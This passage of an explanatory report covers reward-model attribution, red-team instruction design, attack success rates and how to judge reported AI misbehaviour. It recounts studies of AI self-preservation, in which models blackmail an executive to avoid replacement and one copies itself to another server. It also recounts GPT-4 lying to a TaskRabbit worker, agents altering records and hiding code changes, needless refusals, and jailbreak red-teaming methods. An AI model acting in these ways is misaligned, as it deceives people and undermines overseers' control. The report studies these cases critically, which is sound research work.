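where $\ell_i$ is the penalty for that comparison, $L$ is the average penalty over the training data, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. A negative susceptibility means that extra weight on the comparison should reduce errors on the test. Like an influence function, this estimates the effect of a small change, but it looks at a whole neighbourhood of models rather than one.

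The researchers also do the calculation in reverse. They specify how they want the test results to change, calculate a set of weights, one for each training comparison, that should produce that change, and train a new reward model with those weights.

They applied this to the preference for long, heavily formatted answers. Their test, RM-Bench, has an easy part in which the correct answer is more elaborate and a hard part in which the wrong answer is. The original reward model scored 87.6% on the easy part and 42.4% on the hard part, so it was relying heavily on style. After reweighting, it scored 73.6% and 56.6%, and its overall accuracy barely changed.

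The researchers had asked for the large drop on the easy part, since a model that ignores style loses the help style gave it there. But RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main measure of success, so improvement on it is less impressive. On RewardBench 2, which was not part of the target, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. A more detailed target raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

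Each weight belongs to a particular comparison, so the researchers could investigate side effects. The first set of weights made the model much worse at judging answers to safety-related questions that an assistant ought to answer. The researchers traced most of the decline to a small class of training comparisons and confirmed the link with an ablation, an experiment that removes the suspected cause. The problem closely resembles that of the health assistant that refuses too much, though the cause here was a change of weights rather than a rater's mistake.

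Weights calculated on one model also worked on a smaller and a larger model of the same family, and partly on a model from another family. This suggests that the weights reflect something about the comparisons themselves. If the result holds more widely, developers could calculate the weights on a small model and use them to train a large one.

### Which method to use

| Question | Method | What the developer needs |
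|---|---|---|
| Do our answer pairs differ in the way we care about? | The autoencoder and naming steps of Movva and colleagues | Pairs of answers, without ratings |
| Which traits go with winning? | The full method of Movva and colleagues | Pairs of answers and raters' choices |
| What rules would reproduce a small group's choices? | Inverse Constitutional AI | A few dozen comparisons and a capable language model |
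| Which subjects and values does the data cover? | Value Imprint | A list of values and thousands of hand-labelled examples |
| Did one rater, contractor or set of instructions change the reward model? | Removal and retraining | A record of who made each rating and under which instructions; many training runs |
| Which ratings should we check for a known fault? | Influence functions | The reward model, its training data and at least 50 or so trusted comparisons |
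| How should we weight the ratings to correct a measured bias? | Susceptibilities | A test that measures the bias, and a second test to catch side effects |

For the health assistant, the developer could first check whether raters tended to prefer refusals. If they did, it could compile a set of needless refusals, use influence functions to rank the ratings by how much they contributed to those refusals, and have a pharmacist read the top few hundred. If many of those came from one contractor, it could remove that contractor's ratings and retrain.

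A trait that is correlated with winning may not be the reason raters chose the answer, as the thrift shop case shows. To test whether it was, the developer would have to show raters pairs of answers that differ only in that trait, such as the same ibuprofen advice with and without a suggestion to see a doctor. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a trait whether or not it caused the raters' choices. A misleading correlation is therefore still worth knowing about before training, even if the developer learns little about the raters from it.

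Knowing what changed the reward model also isn't enough to show what changed the assistant. For the rater with 20 votes, the influence function estimated a difference of 0.07 when the true difference was 0. If the assistant started out giving both answers equally often and the drift penalty β was 0.1, that small error would change the predicted split from 50–50 to 67–33. The refusals might also have come from the example answers or the system prompt, which none of these methods examined. To find out, the developer would have to train the assistant itself with and without the suspect ratings and ask both versions the same questions about painkillers.

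## Writing red-team instructions and reading the results

A developer comparing two versions of the health assistant finds only the faults exposed by the questions it asks. Ordinary questions about painkillers can reveal needless refusals, but they won't show whether a persistent user could get the assistant to approve a dangerous dose. To find that out, the developer needs red-teamers, and it has to decide who they should be, what to tell them and who judges whether they succeeded.

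### Choices before the first attack

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, studied six early red-teaming exercises and listed questions for anyone planning one. Before the exercise, the organiser should decide which version of the model to test, which safeguards to switch on, which faults to look for and how much risk is acceptable. The list also covers who takes part, how much time and access to the model they get, and what instructions they receive. After the exercise, someone has to fix the faults and check that the fixes work.

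These choices affect one another. In the six exercises, crowds of paid workers or event visitors had little time and mostly kept to harms that were easy to provoke. Experts usually had more time and sometimes had a version of the model without its safeguards, and they explored their chosen risks in more detail. If the health assistant's developer gives a hundred members of the public half an hour each, it may collect many rude replies and learn nothing about drug interactions. A pharmacist would know which interactions to ask about but might never word a question as a frightened parent would.

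### Anthropic's open-ended exercise

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early red-teaming exercise with human attackers. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on four types of model in three sizes.

Workers received instructions to "make the AI behave badly", along with a few suggested topics and encouragement to be creative. The instructions did not define harm. After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so each message had two chances to produce something bad. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated their own success from 0 to 4. On average, workers reported success in about 35% of attacks.

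About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, and some workers were much better than others at getting harmful replies. Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for both differences and found that their main comparisons between models still held. But the range of attacks depended heavily on what those 50 people thought of trying.

Pay also affected the attacks. Workers on the main platform earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they could earn more per hour by working quickly than by thinking carefully about each attack. Some wrote one sentence and resubmitted it many times with a word or two changed.

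The exercise missed whole categories of attack. The models were trained on computer code as well as ordinary text, yet the researchers saw no attacks involving code. They could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity, and they write that they don't know how to balance specific guidance with creative freedom. Anthropic's staff also found informally that a model would misbehave when playing a malevolent character, and the released data lacks some of the attacks the staff discovered.

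People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attackers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

The choice of judge changed the main result. Larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones according to the attackers' own ratings, but a reward model's scores indicated that models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew. Anthropic had trained those models to score well on the same reward model, so their good scores are weaker evidence than good scores from an independent judge would have been.

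### Thirteen ways instructions differ

Anthropic's loose instructions were one choice among many. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 228 published exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 that were automated. They found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. The last column of the table shows how they treated each dimension in the experiment they ran next.

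| Dimension | Range in practice | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any harmful behaviour, or one named risk | Varied |
| Length | One line to several hundred words | Measured |
| Examples | None, suggested topics, or complete worked attacks | Measured |
| Definitions of harm | None, one line, or detailed categories with criteria | Measured |
| Expertise | Anyone, or licensed professionals | Fixed |
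| Target and access | A chat window, or direct access to a system that can take actions | Target varied, access fixed |
| Conduct | Strict limits, or an order to ignore ethical constraints | Came with each original text |
| Role | Attacking only, or also judging and reporting | Fixed |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no mark afterwards, or a score during the attack | Fixed |
| Format | Free-form notes, or a required template | Fixed |
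| Resources | Thirty minutes to two weeks, or a set number of queries | Fixed |
| Timing | Everyone together, or each person alone | Fixed |
| Incentives | Pay, prizes or an appeal to safety | Not applicable |

Red-team instructions for people and for models differ most in the conduct they allow. People are usually given limits, such as a ban on destructive actions, while models are often told to disregard legal and ethical constraints, probably because they would otherwise refuse to attack. People also tend to judge an attack after it ends, whereas an automated attacker often receives a score after each attempt and uses it to improve the next one.

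Two organisations can therefore test the same system for the same harm with instructions that have almost nothing in common.

### An experiment with 22,500 attacks

To measure how much this matters, Feffer and colleagues changed only the instructions, keeping the attacker and method constant. They started with five real sets of instructions written for human red-teamers. One came from Anthropic's 2022 exercise and the others from Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

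The model GLM-4.7-Flash rewrote each of the five texts to target each of three harms (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. The lowest level named only the broad harm, the middle level named a type of harm within it, and the highest added one specific request.

The same model then wrote 100 attacks for each set. These attacks failed when sent unchanged, so the researchers used PAIR, an existing automated method, to refine them over repeated attempts. They aimed the attacks at five models with publicly available weights, for a total of 45 × 100 × 5 = 22,500 attacks, and got 20,812 usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10. The attack success rate is the share of replies that scored 6 or more.

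| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Broad harm named | 18.3% |
| Type of harm named | 16.1% |
| Specific request added | 17.3% |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal. They also suggest that short instructions let the attacker use its existing knowledge, long ones give it useful material, and medium ones restrict it without helping much. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. After adjustment for the other properties, short instructions did better than long ones, the reverse of their order in the table.

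Success followed opposite patterns for different types of harm, which the averages for specificity don't show. For loss of autonomy, success fell from 19.2% with the broadest instructions to 15.3% with the most specific, and for physical harm it fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level, then rose to 22.7% with the most specific instructions.

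The effect of more specific instructions also depended on the target model. Against GLM-5.2, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% at the two more specific levels. A team that used only specific instructions would have called this model well defended and missed its weakness to broader requests. Against Mistral-Small, success rose from 11.5% to 15.7% as the instructions became more specific.

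Changing the "specificity" level also changes both the subject and the amount of detail. The middle level was loss of intellectual property for autonomy and loss of life for physical harm. A model may have stronger safeguards on one of these subjects than another, so some of the difference may come from the subject rather than the amount of detail.

### The harm named and the model attacked

Feffer and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the harm named in the instructions matters nearly as much as the model under attack. They base this on a comparison of odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 17% means odds of 0.17 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.20.

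Their statistical model gives every harm and every target its own adjustment to the logarithm of the odds. It then estimates how widely the adjustments spread, as a standard deviation:

$$e^{0.214} \approx 1.24 \quad \text{(harm named)} \qquad e^{0.273} \approx 1.31 \quad \text{(model attacked)}$$

Changing the harm therefore typically multiplies or divides the odds of success by about 1.24, and changing the model by about 1.31. If the odds increase by these factors, a success rate of 17% would rise to about 20% with a change of harm and about 21% with a change of model.

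The two effects look similar partly because the five targets were similarly easy to attack. When the researchers added an unnamed proprietary frontier model, the standard deviation for the target rose from 0.273 to 1.742. The multiplier then becomes about 5.7, and dividing the odds by 5.7 lowers a 17% success rate to 3.5%. "Nearly as much as the model" is therefore fair for these five models, but not for the difference between them and a well-defended one. Even among the five, a standard deviation estimated from three harms and five models is rough.

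### How far to trust the effects

When the frontier model was added, all four properties of the instructions still had effects in the same direction, although the evidence on definitions weakened slightly, from a *p*-value of 0.042 to 0.050. The main patterns also recurred when a frontier model replaced GLM-4.7-Flash as the attacker.

However, both attackers were models, and the original instructions were written for people. A person won't refuse the job because a definition mentions something unpleasant, and reading the definition may help them understand the task. A person can also get bored, skip the long version or ask the organiser what a sentence means. Feffer and colleagues accept that simulations can't replace studies with people, and they hope their simulations will prompt such studies.

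A second weakness concerns examples and definitions, which the researchers did not assign at random. They recorded whether each of the five original texts contained them:

| | Defines harm | Doesn't define harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives examples** | UK AISI | Anthropic |
| **Gives no examples** | Meta | KAIST, Gray Swan |

The result for examples thus compares two documents with three others, and any of their differences in tone, rules and purpose could have produced some of the gap. The labels are also imprecise. GLM-4.7-Flash received a definition of the target harm every time it rewrote the texts, so instructions labeled as having no definition may still contain parts of one. The researchers also measured length rather than assigning it. The evidence is better for the choice of harm and the level of detail, which they varied deliberately.

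All the rates depend on one classifier. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that another classifier could have given completely different figures, and that a single rate counts mild and severe harms alike.

The four measured properties explain about 6% of the variation in results (R² = 0.062). Adding the harm, the original text and the target model raises this to 10%. The rest presumably comes from the wording of the attack and from chance. The measured properties can still matter over many attacks, since the gap between 14.4% and 21.7% amounts to 73 more harmful replies per thousand attacks.

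A developer therefore has good reason to test several harms, using instructions at several levels of detail, before it calls a model safe. Higher scores for instructions without definitions are a much weaker reason to delete the definitions. Without them, two red-teamers may count different things as success, and the difference won't be visible in the success rate.

A large developer could afford to test this directly with people. It could write four versions of one text, one with examples, one with definitions, one with both and one with neither, and randomly assign red-teamers to them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one for examples, it would need about 430 independent attempts with examples and 430 without. But attempts by the same person resemble one another. With 20 attempts per person and a correlation of 0.1 between them, it would need about 1,250 attempts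 in each group, or about 63 people per group.

### What an attack success rate counts

Developers often use attack success rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a new version improves on the last. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the evidence often doesn't support such claims. They compare the problem to a medical trial that sets two-year survival on a new drug against three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair however many patients took part.

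In their account, a success rate estimates the chance that an attack succeeds under a given threat model. The threat model specifies what counts as success, what harmful requests attackers make, and what conditions attackers work under. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying chances and each rate measures its chance accurately.

Studies often break the first condition by counting attempts differently. Suppose every harmful request has a 2% chance of working each time a red-teamer sends it. Sending each request once gives a success rate of 2%. If the red-teamer instead sends each request 50 times and counts it as a success when any reply is harmful, the rate is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, even though the model is equally safe.

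The average success rate for single attempts isn't enough to calculate the rate for repeated attempts. If 2% of requests always work and the rest never do, the rate for single attempts is again 2%, and it stays at 2% after 50 attempts. In a test with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The average success rate for single attempts stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the chances of success for individual prompts varied far more. A report therefore needs to give the number of attempts per request, the rule for counting them and the model's settings.

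Errors by the judge break the second condition. Suppose model A gives harmful replies to 5% of attacks and model B to 10%. If the judge catches 90% of the harmful replies but also flags 10% of the harmless ones, the measured rates would be 14% for A and 18% for B. B's true rate is twice A's, but its measured rate is only about 1.3 times as high. If the judge also makes more errors on one model's writing style, the measured rates can differ even when the true rates are the same.

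*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that small evaluations can miss rare failures, and distinguishes gaps in the evidence that more data would close from those it would not. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no successes in 300 attempts about 5% of the time. With 3,000 failed attacks, that upper limit drops to 0.1%, but it still applies only to attacks like those in the test. Ten times as many conversations with Anthropic's crowdworkers might still have included no attacks involving code.

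Whether a single bad reply reflects a tendency in the model or is a fluke depends on how the tester obtained it.

### From attacks to training data

Red-team results can also change the model. Anthropic used its workers' choices between two replies to train a reward model, and collected far more attacks on one version, 17,739 of them, largely for this purpose. The company NAVER Cloud went further with its Korean model. NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes a procedure in which the same person attacks, judges and rewrites:

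1. The annotator receives a topic, such as illegal activities or professional advice, and a method of attack, such as role-playing or a false premise.
2. They write a message and send it to several versions of the model at once.
3. They score each reply for harmlessness and give it an overall score. If two replies are equally safe, the more helpful one gets the higher overall score.
4. If no reply earns a perfect score, they write a better one.
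5. The conversation continues from the most harmful reply, for up to seven turns.

The overall scores become preference comparisons for RLHF, and the rewritten replies become example answers, so one attack can be used in two stages of training. Because each conversation continues from the worst reply, the later turns provide examples, which a collection of single questions would lack, of how to respond after the model has begun to go wrong.

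As with Anthropic's evasive assistant, the rules for judging replies matter as much as the attacks. NAVER Cloud told annotators to offer objective information within safe limits or suggest an alternative, rather than simply reject the request. This guidance applies to questions like the one about ibuprofen, because the company's risk categories include medical advice that could harm users.

Developers now publish less detail about this step. Anthropic's 2026 documents for Claude Opus 5 mention adversarial testing and preference data, but those entries don't show how many red-team prompts were used in training or what the preferred replies to them looked like.

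### Attack coverage and needless refusals

A model trained on attacks has to learn what made the preferred reply correct. Suppose the health assistant's developer collects 500 attempts to get a dangerous dose approved and only 50 ordinary questions about doses. A model that declined every question mentioning a dose would be correct on 500 of the 550 prompts, or 91%. If the developer adds 450 more ordinary questions, declining them all would be correct only half the time, so training will push the model to distinguish attacks from ordinary questions.

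The model may therefore refuse harmless questions that resemble attacks the red-teamers tried often, and answer harmful questions in areas they didn't test. The results for GLM-5.2 fit the second pattern, since it resisted requests about a severe physical harm better than broader requests. Feffer and colleagues think safety training for open models probably concentrates on physical dangers, but they can't confirm this because they had no access to the training data.

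Anthropic's exercise is evidence for the first half. Its most attack-resistant models generated 16 replies to each message and showed only the two that the reward model scored as least harmful. Ganguli and colleagues believe these models resisted attacks largely by giving evasive replies.

An attack success rate doesn't show whether a model refuses harmless questions, because a model that refuses everything scores a perfect 0%. The developer needs a second test made of harmless questions that resemble the attacks. For each attempt to get the model to approve an overdose, a red-teamer could write a legitimate question on the same subject, such as what to do after taking two tablets by mistake. The developer could use half of these pairs for training and the rest for the test.

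The developer should also weight the two rates by how often each kind of question arrives. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, of which 20 are attacks. New training cuts the attack success rate from 15% to 5%, but raises refusals of ordinary questions from 3% to 12%. Each day the assistant gives two fewer harmful replies and refuses about 900 more ordinary questions. The developer might accept that trade-off if the two replies would have approved fatal doses. If they would only have been rude, it should probably keep the old version and collect more harmless questions before training again.

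## Judging whether a reported behaviour came from the model or the tester

A red-team exercise can produce thousands of replies, and the public often hears about only one, such as a lie, a threat or a claim to have feelings. The tester always contributed something to that reply, because models respond to what people give them, though headline writers tend to attribute it to the model alone.

Suppose a newspaper reports that the health assistant threatened to tell a user's employer about her painkiller use. The same quoted threat could appear whether the assistant makes such threats to ordinary users or a tester told it to play a blackmailer, tried 400 wordings and published the worst reply.

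### Checking a report step by step

1. Obtain the whole conversation, including the system prompt, the model version and its settings.
2. Mark each step that a person supplied, such as the goal, the tools, a false identity, a hint or the removal of harmless options.
3. Ask how many attempts the tester made, counting those with earlier versions of the prompt.
4. Run the test again with neutral wording.
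5. Run it with one element removed at a time.
6. Compare the results with a control, a version without the supposed cause.
7. State whether the result shows an ability or a tendency, and under what conditions.

Readers can do the first three from good records, but the next three require access to the model. Neutral wording matters because testers often write forceful instructions. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) recounts a test by the company Apollo Research in which a chatbot was told to pursue renewable energy "at all cost" and then copied itself to another server. A neutral version would give it the same goal without saying that nothing else mattered.

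The last step uses the distinction between ability and tendency from *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). An ability is something a model can do, for example when told to, while a tendency is something it is inclined to do, including when nobody has asked. If the health assistant threatens a user because a tester told it to play a blackmailer, that shows only an ability. To show a tendency, the tester would need to count threats in conversations where nobody asked for them.

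### What repeated attempts can show

If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, a tester who does 300 runs has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once ($1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$) and being able to take a screenshot.

| True rate | Seen at least once in 10 runs | In 100 runs | In 300 runs |
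|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

For the same reason, the true rate of threats could still be as high as about 1% after 300 runs without a threat. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after $n$ such runs is $3/n$. If exactly one of 300 runs produces a threat, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 1.8%.

These figures hold only if the tester kept the prompt the same. Testers usually rewrite a prompt that fails, and choosing the best of many prompts inflates the apparent rate. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts ten times each, and every prompt truly works 10% of the time. There is a 77% chance that at least one will work three or more times. The tester can get an unbiased rate by no longer editing the chosen prompt, running it again and counting only the new runs.

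### The LaMDA interview

In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published an interview with LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot, as evidence that it was sentient. Google denied this and put him on leave. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) explains that he and a collaborator joined several chat sessions into one and edited some of their own prompts, but never LaMDA's responses. According to TweakTown, there were nine conversations over two days, and Lemoine's memo says the pair edited them partly for "narrative coherence".

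Editing a prompt can change the meaning of the response even if the response is left untouched, because an answer depends on the question. Lemoine labelled the edited prompts, but the labels don't show the original wording. Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* reports that Lemoine and his collaborator also rearranged the material, so readers can't be sure what LaMDA had received before each response. Readers also can't tell what was left out.

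Some of the questions were leading. Curtis and Savulescu quote one in which Lemoine says he assumes LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks if this is true. LaMDA replied, "Absolutely." Later tests have found that language models often agree with whatever opinion the user states. A simple control would have been to start two new conversations, one assuming that LaMDA wanted people to know it was *not* sentient and one with no assumption. If LaMDA had agreed with both the original assumption and the opposite one, its agreement would have been no evidence of sentience.

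Lemoine writes in the memo that LaMDA expressed a wish to be known and respected "sometimes prompted and sometimes not". Unprompted statements would be better evidence, but readers of a rearranged transcript can't reliably pick them out. The interview shows that LaMDA could write fluently about having feelings when invited to, but not how often it would have done so unprompted.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

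OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 described a test in which the model got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold the story on television as proof that AI can manipulate people. Quanta Magazine notes that the system card left out the prompts and the testers' interventions.

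The testers later disclosed much of their part in Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, an account with a redacted transcript. It allows a reader to divide up the episode:

| Step | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The plan to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service | The testers |
| A TaskRabbit account, the false name Mary Brown and a debit card | The testers |
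| The text of the job advert and the offer of $20 | GPT-4 |
| Typing, clicking and taking screenshots | A researcher, on GPT-4's commands |
| The idea of asking the same worker to solve a CAPTCHA at login | A researcher, who replaced GPT-4's own plan |
| Hiding that it was a robot, and the excuse about eyesight | GPT-4 |

At the login page, GPT-4 had planned to delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would not have worked. The researcher replaced that plan by writing that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one puzzle, then asked about robots when a second appeared. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The second puzzle had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the test.

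The test is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could plan and carry out such a scheme alone. The lie is better evidence of the model's own behaviour, because nobody in the published transcript told the model to lie. But the testers had given it a human name to use, which made an honest answer awkward, and they redacted the exact wording of the prompts. A rerun without the name would show how much the name mattered. The account also describes only one run, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 would have lied.

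Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, criticised the story in 2023. The personal blog post *Modern-day Ghost Stories* recounts her argument that GPT-4 had a lot of human help. Summerfield and colleagues cite her when they complain that the prompts and transcript are not public, but they are only partly right, because a redacted transcript is public. Critics can also be wrong about who did what. Quanta corrected its article four days after publication because it had mischaracterised how people guided the model.

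The testers say they helped the model past apparently trivial obstacles to explore abilities just out of its reach. That is reasonable, provided the report mentions the help. In a later study, they no longer helped when the model got stuck, and intervened only to get around refusals.

### Anthropic's blackmail scenario

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025, gives readers far more to check. Sixteen models from several developers each played Alex, an AI system that manages email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace Alex that afternoon. In the main version, the system prompt also gave Alex the goal of serving American interests, a goal the company was abandoning. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 of 100 runs.

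Anthropic's researchers didn't tell the models to blackmail anyone, but they repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make harmful behaviour more common in two Claude models. They implied that colleagues had already tried to change the executive's mind, that the rest of the board was out of reach, and that his likely successors agreed with him. They also acknowledge that placing the affair so close to the threat may have led models to treat it as something they were expected to use.

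The researchers then removed parts of the scenario. In the second column below, Alex had no assigned goal, and the emails said its replacement would have the same priorities.

| Model | Blackmail with goal conflict and replacement | With replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

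GPT-4.1 resorted to blackmail only when there was a goal conflict, while the threat of replacement was nearly enough by itself for Opus 4 to do so. A single figure for "AI models" would hide this difference. No model blackmailed anyone in a control without either element, although 100 runs without blackmail are still consistent with a rate of up to about 3% for any one model.

In another version, Anthropic told Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or real use, and asked it to consider which. Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was in a test. Anthropic cautiously concludes that artificial tests may underestimate the danger. But the researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, and whatever led it to call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely. The notice also greatly reduced blackmail.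 Even if Opus 4 had blackmailed in every run where it reached no conclusion, the overall rate would have been about 30%, compared with at least 86% without the notice.

### What reruns found

Anthropic published its code, so other people could change the conditions. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* describes a rerun on seven smaller models. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed in 28% of runs and Ministral 8B in 18%, while Llama 3.1 70B did so in 3% and three models never did. The researchers then added three lines to the system prompt, including permission to use personal information to achieve the model's goals. With these lines, two models blackmailed in 61–68% of runs. Another, Phi-4, discussed using the affair in 56% of its responses but blackmailed only once.

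*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* tested a deterrent by telling three leading models how likely an audit was. Their harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose.

In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi relays an informal test suggesting that the self-preservation depended on one line of the system prompt, which mentioned the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Other informal reruns support this only in part. In a more realistic version of the story, none of the ten runs without the line showed self-preserving behaviour, but the original story still produced blackmail without it. Zero cases in ten runs is also compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

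The scoring can also miss the behaviour. *Prism* describes an automated investigation in which small changes to the prompt led GPT-4.1 to blackmail indirectly, for instance by asking an ally to do it. The test's scorers counted blackmail only if the model mentioned the affair in an email to the victim, so they missed these cases.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this evaluation. Anthropic had changed its safety training, and the change may well have worked. But newer models may also recognise a famous test, a possibility raised in the discussion of *From 8B to Frontier*, the sequel to the rerun on smaller models. Testing these explanations would require unfamiliar scenarios and a scorer that catches indirect threats.

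In a 2026 follow-up with different scenarios, Anthropic researchers explored a broad range of simulated workplaces and found agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human proxy. They present these as concrete cases for others to measure and guard against. As with the blackmail, a reader should ask how many settings the researchers tried and how often each failure recurred once they stopped changing the setting. Finding a case in a broad search shows that the failure can happen, but measuring its frequency in ordinary use requires a separate test.

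### The chimpanzee comparison

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming (secretly pursuing goals that people don't want) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers then were excited by anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

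Critics of research on scheming say that many claims rest on anecdotes, that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, and that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming and describe results in language that assumes beliefs and intentions. For example, some researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, then warned that models might hide their abilities. The result is equally consistent with the model following instructions.

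One suggested way to separate the behaviour from a frightening scenario is to test the same conflict in a harmless one. A researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert and then let it learn that another is better. If the model wavers as it did over a shutdown order, the earlier behaviour may reflect contradictory instructions rather than a wish to survive.

Among the cases here, the complaint about anecdotes applies most to TaskRabbit. It applies less to the blackmail study, which had a control, hundreds of runs and published code. The stronger objection to that study is that the researchers closed off the alternatives, which makes the 96% figure a poor guide to anything outside the scenario. Anthropic largely agrees, writing that the research "in no way suggested that models have a penchant for blackmailing people spontaneously", and that it knew of no such case in real use.

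Anthropic defends contrived tests as an early warning. Suppose an assistant does something dangerous in one conversation in 100,000. A tester who runs 3,000 ordinary conversations has only a 3% chance of seeing it, but with a million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times a day. Testers can find the behaviour before release with much less effort by deliberately building situations that provoke it. *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* adds that strange situations arise in practice. It cites a report of an agent that used its training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, though it says the story might be made up.

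Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal worst cases, but they want researchers to establish that the behaviour recurs. They also argue that a model with an ability but no tendency to use it is less dangerous, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. The blackmail study partly counters this argument. When Anthropic told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, so a direct order did not reliably prevent blackmail in that scenario. Mitchell, who thinks the usual argument for self-preserving AI is mistaken, told Quanta Magazine that models with access to people's bank accounts could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing".

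A contrived test can justify a safeguard, such as requiring human approval before an agent sends certain emails, but it can't supply the rate needed for a risk estimate, because that rate also depends on how often comparable situations occur in real use.

### Models' statements about their own experience

A model's claims to have feelings, and its denials, need the same checks as its threats. A developer can train a model to deny having experiences, for example by telling raters to mark down answers that claim them. Project Lily's rule against claims of personal experience is a mild version of this. If raters apply such a rule consistently, the model's denials will partly reflect the rule.

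Suppose, for illustration, that without the rule a model with experiences would deny having them 40% of the time, and a model without experiences would deny having them 80% of the time. A denial would then double the odds that the model has no experiences. If training under the rule raised both figures to 99%, a denial would leave the odds unchanged, so it would no longer be evidence either way.

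This doesn't make the opposite claim more credible. A model that says it is lonely learned to write from text by people who were sometimes lonely, and the user may have asked a leading question, as Lemoine did. To measure the rule's effect, a developer could train one copy of a model on ratings collected under the rule and another on ratings of the same answers collected without it, then ask both copies the same neutral questions. Any consistent difference in their answers would come from the rule, but the similarities could come from the pretraining text, so the experiment wouldn't settle whether either copy had experiences.

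Some researchers look for evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist interviewed by Quanta, argues that a system could care about its own survival only if it had to keep itself going through its own activity, as a living cell does. Today's language models don't meet this condition, since what they write doesn't keep them running. Other researchers may reject his condition, but rating instructions can't change whether a model meets it.

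## Deciding which prompts and feedback to publish

If raters were told to mark down a model's claims to have feelings, outsiders can't interpret its denials unless the developer discloses that rule. A red-team result likewise means little without the red-teamers' instructions, the number of attempts and the criteria for judging the outputs. But publishing every prompt and all the feedback may reveal private information, such as a user's illness, or give a working attack to someone who wants to use it.

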